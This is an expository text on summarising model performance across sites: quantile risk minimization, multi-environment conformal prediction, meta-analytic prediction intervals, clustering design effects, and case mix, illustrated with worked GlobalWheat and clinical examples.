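Eastwood and colleagues propose a target for new sites that lies between the average and the worst case. They assume that domains, such as the hospitals that might use a model, are drawn from an unknown probability distribution Q. On each domain e, a model f has a risk Rᵉ(f), which is its average loss on that domain's data. Because the domain is random, the risk is too, so each model has its own distribution of risks.

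The α-quantile of that distribution is the smallest number t for which

P(Rᵉ(f) ≤ t) ≥ α

Quantile risk minimization chooses the model with the smallest t. Higher risk means worse performance, so the 90th percentile of risk corresponds to the 10th percentile of a performance score. Setting α to 0.5 minimizes the median risk, and setting it to 1 minimizes the worst-case risk, ignoring domains with zero probability.

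The choice of α can change which model is better. Suppose error rates are normally distributed across hospitals, with a mean of 15% and a standard deviation of 3 points for model A, and a mean of 13% and a standard deviation of 10 points for model B. Model B has the lower median, but at α = 0.9 its quantile is 25.8%, compared with 18.8% for model A. Model A has the lower quantile whenever α exceeds about 0.61, so a hospital that wants a high probability of acceptable performance would prefer it despite its higher average error.

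In practice, researchers only have risks from m training domains. The plain distribution of these values gives no chance to a risk above the largest one, although by the rank argument a new domain exceeds it with probability 1/(m + 1). Eastwood and colleagues therefore smooth the distribution by replacing each observed risk Rᵢ with a small normal curve of width h:

estimated P(R ≤ t) = (1/m) Σ Φ((t − Rᵢ)/h)

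where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The right-hand tail now extends beyond the largest observed risk.

For example, if five sites have error rates of 10%, 12%, 13%, 15% and 20%, a standard rule sets h at about 2.9 points. The smoothed distribution then gives an 11% chance that a new site's error exceeds 20%. This is more realistic than zero, though lower than the 17% that the rank argument gives on average. The estimated 95% and 99% quantiles are about 22% and 25%. No site had an error that high, so these figures depend heavily on the choice of h. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that different rules for choosing h amount to different assumptions about the tail.

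As α approaches 1, the estimated quantile depends more and more on the spread of the risks, and training favours models whose risk is the same in every domain. This can make a model drop unstable predictors. In one simulated example, a model can predict the outcome from its cause, its effect or both. The effect is the better predictor, but its reliability varies between domains. With α near 1, the model relies only on the cause. Eastwood and colleagues prove a similar result for linear models, assuming that predictions from the true causes have the same risk in every domain.

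### How many domains a quantile needs

The method also has a general guarantee that, with high probability, for every model under consideration, the estimated α-quantile lies within ε₁ of the true quantile at level α − ε₂. The error in the risk, ε₁, shrinks as each domain supplies more data, but the error in the probability level, ε₂, shrinks only as the number of domains grows. With few hospitals, a limit estimated to hold at 95% of sites may hold at only 85%, however many patients each hospital contributes.

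Testing a finished model at 100 randomly chosen sites still leaves considerable uncertainty about the 5th percentile of its scores. If the fifth-lowest score is used as the estimate, the share of all sites below that score has a 95% range of about 2% to 10%. With ten sites, the 5th percentile falls below the lowest observed score more often than not, and any estimate of it relies on smoothing or on an assumed shape for the distribution.

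*How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) also objects that training risks may be poor estimates of test risks, because the model has been fitted to the training domains. If the model fits all of them well, its training risks will be low and similar, and the estimated quantile will be too optimistic. Calculating the quantile from sites outside the training data avoids this problem for evaluation, but not for training.

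### What the experiments found

Eastwood and colleagues first tested their algorithm, EQRM, on simulated data with 1,000 domains and a known distribution. As intended, training for a given quantile produced the lowest risk at that quantile. The quantile estimates became less accurate with fewer domains.

The paper's best real-data test used the iWildCam animal photos, with 243 cameras for training and 48 new ones for testing. The table gives the risk on the new cameras, so lower numbers are better.

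| Training method | Mean | Median | 90% quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| CORAL | 1.27 | 0.73 | 2.66 | 4.98 |
| EQRM, α = 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| EQRM, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Training for the 90% quantile reduced the risk at that quantile by a third compared with ERM, and α = 0.99 gave the lowest risk on the worst camera. Group DRO, which optimizes for the worst training cameras, was worse than ERM in every column, including the one for the worst new camera.

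However, the results do not isolate the effect of targeting a quantile. EQRM also reduced the mean risk by a quarter, and there is no particular reason to expect that from a method aimed at the tail. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the 48 test cameras may be unrepresentative. With α = 0.25, EQRM did slightly worse than ERM even at the 25% quantile, which it was meant to improve. The extreme quantiles also depend on very few cameras.

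OGB-MolPCBA, the molecule dataset, had 43,793 test domains. Mean risk was slightly lower for ERM (0.051) than for EQRM with α = 0.99 (0.053), but EQRM had a lower 90% quantile (0.11, against 0.13 for ERM) and a much lower maximum (7.16, against 16.04). The difference in the maximum is the largest of these but the weakest evidence, because domains have only 3.6 molecules on average, and the highest of nearly 44,000 risks could easily come from one or two unusual molecules.

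A third test used Colored MNIST, where colour predicts the digit's class in two training domains but usually indicates the wrong class in the test domain. After a period of ordinary training, EQRM reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 27.9% for ERM and 29.0% for group DRO. A model trained on grey digits, which cannot use colour, reached 72.1%. This shows that EQRM can learn to ignore an unstable clue, but not that α is a reliable probability, because two domains are too few to estimate a distribution and the test domain was deliberately unlike both.

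On five DomainBed datasets, EQRM averaged 64.1%, compared with 63.3% for ERM and 64.6% for CORAL. Eastwood and colleagues did not compare quantiles there because four to six domains per dataset are too few. They recommend that benchmarks include many test domains and report several quantiles of performance, since an average or a worst case alone can mislead.

α approximates a real probability of success only if the training and future domains are independent draws from the same distribution. Eastwood and colleagues concede that this is rarely true of hospitals, which share funders and suppliers. They suggest choosing 100 US hospitals at random, training a model on their data, and using it in all US hospitals. This would be expensive, but few studies choose their hospitals in a way that supports treating α as a probability of success.

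### Guarantees for a new environment

The rank argument can also produce guarantees about individual predictions at a new site. Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, put a margin around each prediction so that the resulting range should contain the true outcome. Their aim is for the ranges to contain at least, say, 95% of outcomes in a new environment, with a chance of at most δ that the environment falls short. The simpler of their two methods has three steps:

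1. Divide the environments into a training set and a calibration set, and fit a model on the training set.
2. In each of the K calibration environments, find the margin that would contain 95% of the true outcomes.
3. Put the K margins in order, and use the one in position (1 − δ)(K + 1), rounded up, for the new environment.

If the environments are exchangeable, so are the margins they need. The new environment therefore needs a larger margin than all K calibration environments with probability 1/(K + 1), which is also the probability that a new hospital scores below the minimum. If δ is smaller than 1/(K + 1), no finite margin comes with a guarantee.

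Duchi and colleagues encountered this limit when estimating dopamine concentrations from electrical measurements. They had 15 electrodes with about 20,000 observations each, and in each experiment they used five electrodes to build the ranges and ten to test them. With δ below 0.33, the method returned the entire possible range, from 0 to 2,000 units, for every prediction. Splitting five electrodes in half can leave only two for calibration, which puts the limit at 1/(2 + 1), or about 0.33, regardless of how many observations each electrode has.

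The second method finds each environment's margin by leave-one-out evaluation, which produces one model per environment. To get the final range, it subtracts the chosen margin from the lowest of these models' predictions and adds the margin to the highest. The method makes better use of scarce environments, and it gave narrower ranges than the first method with five electrodes. The first method gave smaller sets of possible species with 50 wildlife cameras. Both methods achieved the intended coverage in both applications.

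The ranges were often wide. Duchi and colleagues found that one outlier could widen the ranges for every new site, because when δ is small, the margin comes from the most difficult calibration environments.

A weaker guarantee covers a single patient from a new hospital, on average over hospitals. It can hold even if coverage is low at some hospitals. For example, coverage of 95% at nine hospitals in ten and 45% at the tenth averages 90%. This guarantee also needs many sites. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, explain that the standard method must aim above its nominal level to allow for the unseen group. With nine calibration hospitals and a target of 90%, it must use the largest error seen at any of them.

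When the hospitals are known in advance, a method can instead aim for coverage at each one. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) does this for patients whose hospital is unknown, and notes that calibrating on pooled data guarantees coverage only for the mixture of hospitals in the sample.

Pooling can also hide poor coverage in an evaluation. You, Ou and colleagues (2026) predicted deaths in intensive care using records from 82 US hospitals in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*. They calibrated separately for patients with and without a particular measurement, such as a laboratory test. With test patients pooled, this moved coverage in the worse of the two groups closer to its target for all three kinds of model. When they evaluated hospitals separately, the gain shrank for two kinds of model and became a loss for the third.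 Errors in opposite directions at different hospitals had partly cancelled out in the pooled figures.

### Comparing the assumptions

The rank argument applies to a model's overall error as well as to its individual predictions. When applied to overall error, it is closer to the clinical prediction interval. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) construct ranges for a model's error in a new domain. They used 44 groups of people who had put a cash value on gambles, and tested how well models fitted to one group predicted the values in another. They measured errors relative to the lowest error that any of the models could achieve in the new group.

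Flexible machine learning methods were slightly better than economic models for most groups when trained and tested on data from the same group. In new groups, the range for a standard economic model was 1.02 to 2.62 times the lowest achievable error, and for a random forest, a machine learning method, it was 1.02 to 6.42 times. Each range has a guaranteed coverage of 81%. The upper ends show a risk that did not appear in the within-group tests. This risk arose mainly when the new group had faced different gambles, and the two methods' ranges were nearly identical for groups that had faced the same ones.

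The ranges depend on the sites being exchangeable, as does the clinical interval, but the two approaches differ in most other respects.

| | Normal-theory interval | Rank-based limit |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution across sites | Normal, perhaps after a transformation | Any shape |
| Chance error in site scores | Subtracted when estimating τ² | Left in the scores |
| Quantity forecast | True performance at a new site | Score in a test of similar size |
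| Fewest sites for a 95% lower limit | 3 | 19 |
| Can the limit lie below every observed score? | Yes | No |

Suppose five large sites have scores with a standard deviation of 5 points. The normal-theory 95% lower limit is about 13 points below their mean, whereas the worst of five sites is on average only 6 points below it. No site has scored near the lower limit, so its position depends on assuming a normal tail. The rank-based method makes no such assumption, but with five sites its highest confidence level is 83%, with the lowest observed score as the limit.

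Neither approach is reliable if new sites differ systematically from tested ones, but the error is limited when the differences are moderate. If no kind of site is more than twice as common among future sites as among tested ones, no outcome can be more than twice as likely, so the chance that the next site scores below the worst of 19 tested sites rises from 5% to at most 10%. Andrews and colleagues derive a more general bound, which also covers other quantiles but is looser in this case, at 17%. No such bound exists for a kind of hospital that the study could never have included.

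## How do the summaries compare on the same results?

Few benchmarks print a score for every test site, so readers can rarely calculate all the summaries from the same results. GlobalWheat is an exception. Its task is to draw a box around every wheat head in a photo of a field, and Koh and colleagues list a model's accuracy for each of 21 test sessions. The arithmetic would be the same for 21 hospitals. The model is a standard one from 2021, so its scores are useful here only for illustrating the calculations. Researchers still use the wheat photos to test newer models, as in *FoMo4Wheat* (2025).

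A session is a set of photos taken at one place and time with one camera. The model was trained on sessions from Europe and tested on sessions from North America and Australia. The accuracy for a photo is the number of wheat heads found, divided by the total of heads found, heads missed and false detections. A session's score is the average accuracy over its photos, averaged again over three training runs. The scores below use 720 photos, half of the test set, because Koh and colleagues needed the other half to train a comparison model.

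| Institution | Accuracy of each session in percent (number of photos) |
|---|---|
| University of Saskatchewan, Canada | 77.1 (100) |
| Kansas State University, US | 53.2 (50), 52.7 (50), 48.9 (48), 48.7 (30) |
| TERRA-REF project, US | 17.9 (72), 16.0 (53) |
| CIMMYT, a crop research centre in Mexico | 48.0 (35), 58.2 (39), 63.3 (30) |
| University of Queensland, Australia | 29.0 (11), 76.5 (8), 54.3 (7), 60.6 (15), 38.6 (15), 71.9 (15), 62.8 (9), 46.5 (21), 43.6 (17), 39.6 (53), 33.5 (42) |

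### Calculating each summary

| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | Sum of accuracy × photos, divided by photos: 34,465 / 720 | 47.9 |
| Session average | 1,040.9 / 21 | 49.6 |
| Median | 11th of the 21 scores in order | 48.9 |
| 10th percentile | 3rd lowest score | 29.0 |
| Worst session | Lowest score | 16.0 |
| Best session | Highest score | 77.1 |
| Standard deviation over sessions | √(5,667 / 20), where 5,667 is the sum of squared distances from 49.6 | 16.8 |
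| Standard error of the session average | 16.8 / √21 | 3.7 |
| 95% confidence interval for the average | 49.6 ± 1.96 × 3.7 | 42 to 57 |
| 95% prediction interval for a new session | 49.6 ± 2.09 × √(16.8² + 3.7²) | 14 to 86 |

The last row uses the clinical formula with 19 degrees of freedom and, for now, the raw standard deviation in place of τ. On the logit scale, which many clinical statisticians would prefer, the interval is 16 to 83.

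The pooled average, session average and median are within two points of one another. Only eight of the 21 sessions have scores inside the confidence interval for the average, so someone who saw only those three figures might wrongly conclude that the model finds about half the wheat heads everywhere.

The pooled and session averages are close partly by luck. The largest session, from Saskatchewan, has the highest score, and the second largest, from TERRA-REF, has the second lowest, so their effects on the pooled average largely cancel. Without the Saskatchewan session, the pooled average would fall 4.7 points to 43.2, while the session average would fall 1.4 points to 48.2.

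In *Global Wheat Head Dataset 2021*, David, Serouart and colleagues (2021) explain that the original wheat competition, held in 2020, had a similar problem. It averaged accuracy over all test photos, which gave the largest sets of photos too much influence on the ranking. They replaced that score with one that averages within each session and then across sessions.

The 10th percentile depends on the rule used to calculate it. With 21 scores, the usual interpolation rule in software gives the third lowest score, 29.0. Another common rule gives 20.1, which is a fifth of the way from the second lowest score, 17.9, to the third. The results differ this much because those two scores are far apart.

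### How many new sessions would fall below a limit?

Suppose a wheat breeder needs an accuracy of at least 40%. One estimate of the chance of failure is the share of tested sessions below that minimum, which is 6 of 21. If the minimum is 30%, the share is 3 of 21.

The other estimate comes from the normal model behind the prediction interval. A limit of 40 is 9.6 points below the average, and dividing −9.6 by √(16.8² + 3.7²), or 17.2, gives −0.56. A t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom has 29% of its probability below −0.56. For a limit of 30, the same calculation gives −1.14 and a probability of 14%.

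Counting also gives 29% and 14%, so the normal curve fits the middle and the moderately low scores well. It is less accurate for the lowest scores, where counting gives 10% for a limit of 20% and the curve gives 5%.

Both methods use the same 21 scores, so their agreement does not make either one precise. Even if the sessions were independent, three failures out of 21 would be compatible with a true failure rate between 3% and 36%.

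### Removing chance from the scores

Both estimates describe observed scores, but a deployment failure depends on true performance. Some sessions have so few photos that chance could have a large effect on their scores. Three have fewer than ten, and in two of these, most photos in the full session contain no wheat heads. An empty photo scores 100% if the model draws no boxes and 0% if it draws any. In the session with eight photos, one empty photo can change the session's score by 12.5 points.

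The deviations that Koh and colleagues print beside the scores describe variation over training runs, so they do not measure this error. They range from 0.7 points to 14.4 points for the session with eight photos.

The published scores do, however, set an upper limit on the chance error. The accuracy for a photo lies between 0 and 1, so in a session with average accuracy a and n photos, the standard error is at most

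√(a(1 − a) / n)

This is 15 points for the session with eight photos and 4 points for Saskatchewan. Averaged over the 21 sessions, the corresponding variance is at most 112. Variation between training runs adds about 7, after averaging over three runs. Subtracting both from the observed variance of 283 leaves at least about 164, so τ is between 13 and 17 points. With a τ of 13, the 95% interval for true accuracy at a new session would run from about 22 to 77.

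The wider interval of 14 to 86 is closer to a forecast of the score a new session of similar size would get. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*, use "prediction interval" for this wider kind, which includes the new site's own chance error. Readers therefore need to check which of the two quantities a published interval covers.

Li and colleagues also describe a way to remove chance before counting sites. Each score yₖ moves towards the average by an amount that depends on its chance variance sₖ²:

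calibrated score = μ̂ + (yₖ − μ̂) × √(τ² / (τ² + sₖ²))

Calibration moves scores from small sites a lot but barely changes those from large sites. The square root keeps the spread of the calibrated scores close to τ. *Analytic methodology for childhood predictor analyses for wave 1*, a methods paper for an international survey, uses the same formula to estimate the share of countries with effects beyond a preset threshold.

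If the chance errors in the wheat data are as large as possible and τ is 13, the result for the Queensland session with 11 photos rises from 29.0 to about 35, which is above the lower limit. The results for the two TERRA-REF sessions rise by only two or three points.

| Method | Below 40% | Below 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Counting observed scores | 6 of 21 (29%) | 3 of 21 (14%) |
| Normal model, observed scores | 29% | 14% |
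| Counting calibrated scores | 4 of 21 (19%) | 2 of 21 (10%) |
| Normal model, τ of 13 | 24% | 8% |

The last two rows are the lower end of what the data allow, since the real chance errors are probably smaller than the maximum.

### Twenty-one sessions from five institutions

All these calculations treat the 21 sessions as separate draws from one pool. But 11 of them come from the University of Queensland, and six of those were taken at the same site with the same kind of tractor-mounted camera between August and October 2015. In the 2020 version of the dataset, those six were a single set of photos. David and colleagues split them because the stage of growth can affect how well a model detects wheat heads.

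The new definition also changes how much each institution counts in the average. The University of Queensland supplied 30% of the photos but has 52% of the weight in the session average. It would have 20% if each institution counted equally. The choice of unit hardly changes the average here, but it greatly changes the prediction interval. In the table, the average for each larger unit is the mean of its session scores.

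| Unit | Number of units | Average | Standard deviation | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session | 21 | 49.6 | 16.8 | 14 to 86 |
| Place and type of camera | 8 | 49.0 | 16.7 | 6 to 92 |
| Institution | 5 | 50.4 | 21.6 | −25 to 126 |

With institutions as the unit, the prediction interval covers every possible accuracy and some impossible ones. Calculating it on the logit scale removes the impossible values, but the interval still runs from 3% to 97%. Five institutions are too few to usefully predict accuracy at a sixth. Even these intervals may be too narrow. Noma and Schwarzer (2026) warn in *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* that conventional prediction intervals do not fully account for uncertainty in τ².

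The relevant row depends on the user. For another session at Queensland, the natural comparison is the university's own 11 sessions, which give an interval of 13 to 88. A breeder in Argentina is at a new institution, so the last row is more relevant.

Survey statisticians measure the cost of such clustering with the design effect. If ρ is the correlation between sites in the same cluster, and every cluster has m sites, the variance of the average is

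1 + (m − 1)ρ

times what it would be with independent sites. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, gives the example of 600 segments of brain recordings, 20 from each person, with a ρ of 0.6. They carry as much information as about 48 independent segments. Because ρ is rarely known well, the guide advises treating the number of clusters as the main sample size for claims about new ones.

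For the wheat sessions, the calculation has three steps:

1. Split the variance. A standard analysis of variance gives about 173 between institutions and 164 between sessions at the same institution, so ρ is 173 / 337, or 0.51.
2. Find the effective cluster size. With unequal clusters, m is the sum of the squared sizes divided by the sum of the sizes: (1 + 16 + 4 + 9 + 121) / 21, or 7.2.
3. Calculate the design effect, 1 + 6.2 × 0.51, which is about 4.2.

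The 21 sessions therefore carry about as much information as five independent ones, and the standard error of the average is 8.2 points instead of 3.7. The estimate of ρ is very rough, with a 95% interval of about 0.07 to 0.92. The assumption that results vary equally within institutions is also doubtful, since the four Kansas sessions are within five points of one another and the Queensland sessions span 47.5 points.

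The effective number of sites depends on the summary. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) shows that, for a threshold, it depends on whether members of a cluster tend to fall on the same side. In one of the paper's experiments, 1,000 rows of text data were worth 217 independent rows for estimating the median and 621 for the 95th percentile. Applying the same idea to the wheat sessions gives about seven effective sessions for the share below 40%, but only about four for the share below 30%. Both TERRA-REF sessions are below 30%, so they count almost as a single failure. Weighting institutions equally would raise the estimated share below 30% from 14% to 22%.

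Leaving out one institution at a time tests whether the prediction interval covers results from an institution that wasn't used to calculate it. Without the two TERRA-REF sessions, the remaining 19 have an average of 53.0 and a prediction interval of 24 to 82. Both TERRA-REF scores are well below that interval. Every session from the other four institutions is inside the interval calculated without its own institution. The intervals therefore cover 19 of the 21 sessions, or 90%, which is close to the intended 95%, but both sessions they miss are from the same institution, one of only five.

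Resampling the data would not solve the problem. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied the same effect in tests of language models, where many questions come from the same template or software project. Drawing 100 maths questions from 10 templates instead of 100 templates raised the standard deviation of a model's score from 2.7 to 9.2 points. For coding tasks, Qiu calculated 95% intervals by resampling whole projects. These intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time when the tasks came from two projects, and never when they came from one.

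Qiu got better intervals by using other data, such as the results of earlier models on the same benchmark, to estimate the variation between sources. A similar method could help with wheat or hospital data if researchers published site-level scores for more models.

### Two models with the same average

Different summaries can lead to different conclusions about which model is better. For example, suppose a steadier wheat model's score at each session were half as far from 49.6 as the real model's. A score of 16.0 would become 32.8, and a score of 77.1 would become 63.3.

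| Summary | Real model | Steadier model |
|---|---|---|
| Session average | 49.6 | 49.6 |
| Worst session | 16.0 | 32.8 |
| 10th percentile | 29.0 | 39.3 |
| Standard deviation | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| 95% prediction interval | 14 to 86 | 32 to 68 |
| Sessions below 30% | 3 | 0 |
| Sessions below 40% | 6 | 3 |
| Sessions below 60% | 15 | 18 |

The two models tie on average, but the steadier one has the better worst session. Which model fails less often depends on the score a user needs. The steadier model is the better choice for a user who needs 40%, but the more variable one is better for a user who needs 60%, because it reaches 60% at six sessions instead of three. When the required score is above the average, more variation makes success more likely. If the real, more variable model gained one point at every session, it would have the higher average but still fall below 40% at five sessions,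 compared with three for the steadier model.

Real comparisons show similar disagreements. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compares systems that detect fake news in nine subject areas. Two systems had almost the same average accuracy, 91.58% and 91.63%, but in their worst areas they scored 86.96% and 89.66%.

In the wildlife-camera tests by Eastwood and colleagues, which training method did better depended on the summary used. Ordinary training had a lower average risk on new cameras than the method IRM (1.31 against 1.53) and a lower risk on the worst camera (5.25 against 7.46). But IRM had a lower risk at the 90% quantile (2.36 against 2.73), so a user who wanted acceptable results at nine cameras out of ten would choose IRM.

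Two models can have the same average and standard deviation but fail at different numbers of sites. Suppose model C scores 55% at nine sites and 5% at a tenth, while model D scores 65% at five sites and 35% at five others. Both have an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 15.8 points, so their prediction intervals are identical. D has the better worst-site score, but if any score below 40% counts as a failure, C fails at one site and D at five. The normal model gives both a 28% chance of failure, so it overestimates the risk for C and underestimates it for D.

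Sui and Tipton make the same point in *Meta-Analysis Without Normality* (2026) with three smooth distributions, each with a mean and variance of 1. The share below zero is 10% for a skewed distribution, 16% for a normal one and 27% for one with two peaks. They propose building the distribution from a row of small normal curves, with a penalty that keeps the result smooth unless the data clearly show another shape. In their simulations, this gave better estimates of such shares in large meta-analyses with a lot of variation between studies. Twenty-one sessions from five institutions give any method little information about the shape, so plotting all 21 scores is safer.

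## Is a low score the model's failure or the site's difficulty?

The wheat model scored 16.0% and 17.9% at the two TERRA-REF sessions in the United States. It may have learned patterns from European fields that do not hold there, or the photos may be so difficult that any model would do badly on them. The scores cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations, and neither can an average, a quantile or τ² calculated from them.

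Poor labels lower a model's score, just as difficult cases do. Suppose a hospital records the wrong diagnosis for 10% of its patients, at random. A model that is right for 95% of them will agree with the records for only 86%.

### Comparing with a model that knows the site

Researchers usually measure the effect of a new site by comparing in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores. For the wheat photos, these are 77.1% on unseen photos from the European sessions and 51.2% on the full set of test sessions. Koh and colleagues object that the two scores come from different photos. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and crowded heads are harder to tell apart, so even a model trained entirely on the test regions might score below 77.1% there.

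To tell whether a low score is due to the model or the site, WILDS keeps the test data fixed and changes the training data. The ideal comparison, test-to-test, trains a second model only on data from the test sites, using as many examples as the first model had. WILDS does not use it for any dataset because it needs too much data. For wheat, it would take 2,943 labelled photos, about twice the entire test set. For four of its ten datasets, WILDS uses a more practical comparison, mixed-to-test, which replaces some of the training examples with half of the test data and then tests both models on the other half.

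On the wheat photos, the mixed model averaged 63.3% and the outside model 49.6%. Letting the model learn from the test sessions removes 13.7 points of the 27.5-point drop from 77.1% to 49.6%. The other 13.8 points remain, so about half of the apparent drop seems to come from harder photos.

The comparison needs labelled data from every test site, though at Camelyon17's test hospital a single slide raised accuracy by 12 points. It also halves the test set, which makes chance errors about 1.4 times as large. It probably understates the loss from using an outside model, because the mixed model has to fit the old sites as well as the new ones. Only about a quarter of the mixed model's training photos came from the test sessions, so 63.3% is not the best achievable result there.

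When researchers randomly assign many sites to training and testing, the two groups should be about equally difficult, so the simpler comparison is good enough. Koh and colleagues use it for the wildlife cameras and the code repositories.

### Which wheat sessions were difficult?

The gap in this table is the mixed model's accuracy minus the outside model's, in percentage points.

| Session | Outside model | Mixed model | Gap | Outside as a share of mixed |
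|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terraref_2 | 16.0 | 34.7 | 18.7 | 46% |
| Terraref_1 | 17.9 | 48.9 | 31.0 | 37% |
| UQ_1 (Queensland) | 29.0 | 41.8 | 12.8 | 69% |
| KSU_3 (Kansas State) | 48.9 | 73.3 | 24.4 | 67% |
| Usask_1 (Saskatchewan) | 77.1 | 78.3 | 1.2 | 98% |
| Average of all 21 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 13.7 | 78% |

Terraref_2 has the lowest score, but six sessions have a larger gap. Even the mixed model did poorly on the TERRA-REF photos, which Koh and colleagues attribute to strong contrast and to wheat heads hidden under leaves. KSU_3 has the second largest gap, although its score of 48.9% is close to the average and would not stand out in a list of results. The Kansas photos are fairly easy for a model trained on similar ones.

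The ranking of the sites depends on how the loss is measured. The outside model's shortfall from the mixed model is larger at KSU_3 than at Terraref_2 if we subtract their accuracies, but larger at Terraref_2 if we divide them, since it reaches less than half of the mixed model's accuracy there. Neither measure is correct in general, so it is better to publish both models' scores than the gap alone.

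Across the 21 sessions, the outside model's scores have a variance of 283. Since each score equals the mixed model's accuracy minus the gap, we can split this variance between the two according to each one's covariance with the score. The mixed model's accuracy accounts for 66% and the gap for 34%. Most of the variation in scores therefore comes from differences in how difficult the sessions are, at least for this type of model.

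Local data could still prevent most of the failures. If the minimum acceptable accuracy is 40%, the outside model fails at six sessions and the mixed model fails only at Terraref_2. The test favours local training, because the mixed model learned from photos taken in the same session as the test photos. A breeder who labels photos this year may gain less from them next year.

### When local training does not help

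Koh and colleagues also tried this comparison on New York City police records of 506,283 stops of pedestrians suspected of carrying an illegal weapon. Officers found a weapon in 3.5% of the stops. The model predicted whether a pedestrian had a weapon, using 29 facts an officer could observe beforehand. The researchers set a threshold that caught 60% of the weapons and measured precision, the share of flagged pedestrians who had one.

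Precision was 36.2% for white pedestrians but 13.5% for Black pedestrians, and 22.4% in Manhattan but 7.5% in the Bronx. Koh and colleagues then trained one model only on stops of Black pedestrians and another only on stops in the Bronx, keeping the number of training examples the same in each comparison. Precision did not improve, at 13.1% for Black pedestrians and 7.4% in the Bronx.

A shortage of training data is therefore an unlikely cause. Black and Hispanic pedestrians also made up more than 90% of the stops. Koh and colleagues suggest that the outcome is harder to predict from the recorded facts for some groups, and that collecting other facts might help.

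Difficulty in this sense depends on the information the model receives, and it may also reflect how people produced the data. If officers stopped Black pedestrians on weaker grounds, a smaller share of those stopped would have weapons, and precision would be lower for any model, even with more training on the same records.

### Case mix

Clinical statisticians use a related term, case mix, for the range of patients at a site and how common the disease is among them. Case mix affects the C statistic even when every predicted risk is correct.

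| | Hospital E | Hospital F |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in the lower-risk half | 10% | 20% |
| Risk in the higher-risk half | 50% | 40% |
| Patients who have the disease | 60 | 60 |
| Expected C statistic | 0.74 | 0.62 |

At hospital E, the higher-risk half includes 50 of the 60 patients with the disease and 50 of the 140 without it. If we pick one patient with the disease and one without, the model ranks the patient with the disease higher with probability (50 × 90) / (60 × 140), or 0.54. The two tie with probability 0.40, and ties count half, so the score is 0.74. Hospital F's patients are more alike, and the same calculation gives 0.62. No model could do better with the same information, so the lower score at F doesn't show that the model works worse there.

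Riley and colleagues describe this effect in a study of coronary heart disease by Pennells and colleagues. The C statistic was about 0.05 higher for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of patients' ages.

In *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (2015), Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues propose measuring how much the new patients differ from the development sample before interpreting a model's performance. They fit a second model, the membership model, which predicts whether a patient comes from the development sample or the new one. If its C statistic is near 0.5, the samples are alike, and the validation shows little about how the original model would perform in different patients. They also compare the mean and spread of the original model's linear predictor, the predicted risk on the logit scale, between the two samples. A larger spread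 in the new sample should raise the original model's C statistic.

Their example is another leg-clot model, developed on 1,295 primary care patients. In the table, a negative intercept means the predicted risks are too high, and a positive one means they are too low.

| Sample | Membership C | Patients with a clot | Model's C | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | | 22% | 0.79 | 0 | 1 |
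| Primary care, first | 0.56 | 16% | 0.76 | −0.52 | 0.90 |
| Primary care, second | 0.71 | 13% | 0.82 | −0.05 | 0.88 |
| Hospital care | 0.68 | 23% | 0.85 | 0.64 | 1.12 |

The first sample was the most like the development sample, but the model still overestimated risk there. The odds of a clot were about 0.6 times what it predicted. In hospital care, clots were about as common as in the development sample, but the odds were 1.9 times the prediction because patients had a higher risk than their recorded characteristics indicated. Judged by the C statistic alone, the model worked best in hospital care.

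### What C statistic should a site expect?

The model-based C statistic is the value a model would be expected to reach at a site if all its predicted risks were correct. The calculation in the two-hospital example does this for patients at two levels of risk. With individual risks pᵢ and no ties, the general formula is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) over pairs with pᵢ > pⱼ, divided by Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) over all pairs with i ≠ j

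It uses no outcomes, so errors in the model's coefficients show up only when one compares it with the observed C statistic.

In *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016) add a third figure, the C statistic after refitting the model to the new site's patients. Refitting is the clinical counterpart of local training. They developed a model to predict death after brain injury on one trial, where its C statistic was 0.71, and tested it on 14 other studies. Three of those studies illustrate different problems.

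| Study | Observed C | Expected if the model is correct | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| SAP | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| PHARMOS | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

In SLIN, the model did about as well as it could, and the small drop from 0.71 came mostly from a narrower range of patients. The observed figure in SAP is nearly the same, but its patients were more varied, so a correct model should have reached 0.74, which refitting achieves. In PHARMOS, refitting raises the figure by only 0.02, which suggests that the model's predictors (age, movement and pupil reactions) are less informative for those patients.

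A stable C statistic can also hide a problem. In one of Nieboer and colleagues' simulations, the new patients were more varied but the predictor had a weaker effect. The two changes cancelled out, so the C statistic stayed at 0.92, although a correct model would have reached 0.96.

Individual hospitals often have too few patients for a reliable C statistic. In *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019) therefore adjust the predicted risks to each centre's outcomes, moving the adjustments for small centres towards the average, and then calculate the C statistic expected from those risks. They built a model to predict death after brain injury using data from 19 European centres, where the expected C statistic was 0.85. For 36 centres elsewhere, it was 0.83 with the original risks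 and 0.78 with the adjusted ones. Case mix therefore explains about 0.02 of the decline, and poorer predictions about 0.05.

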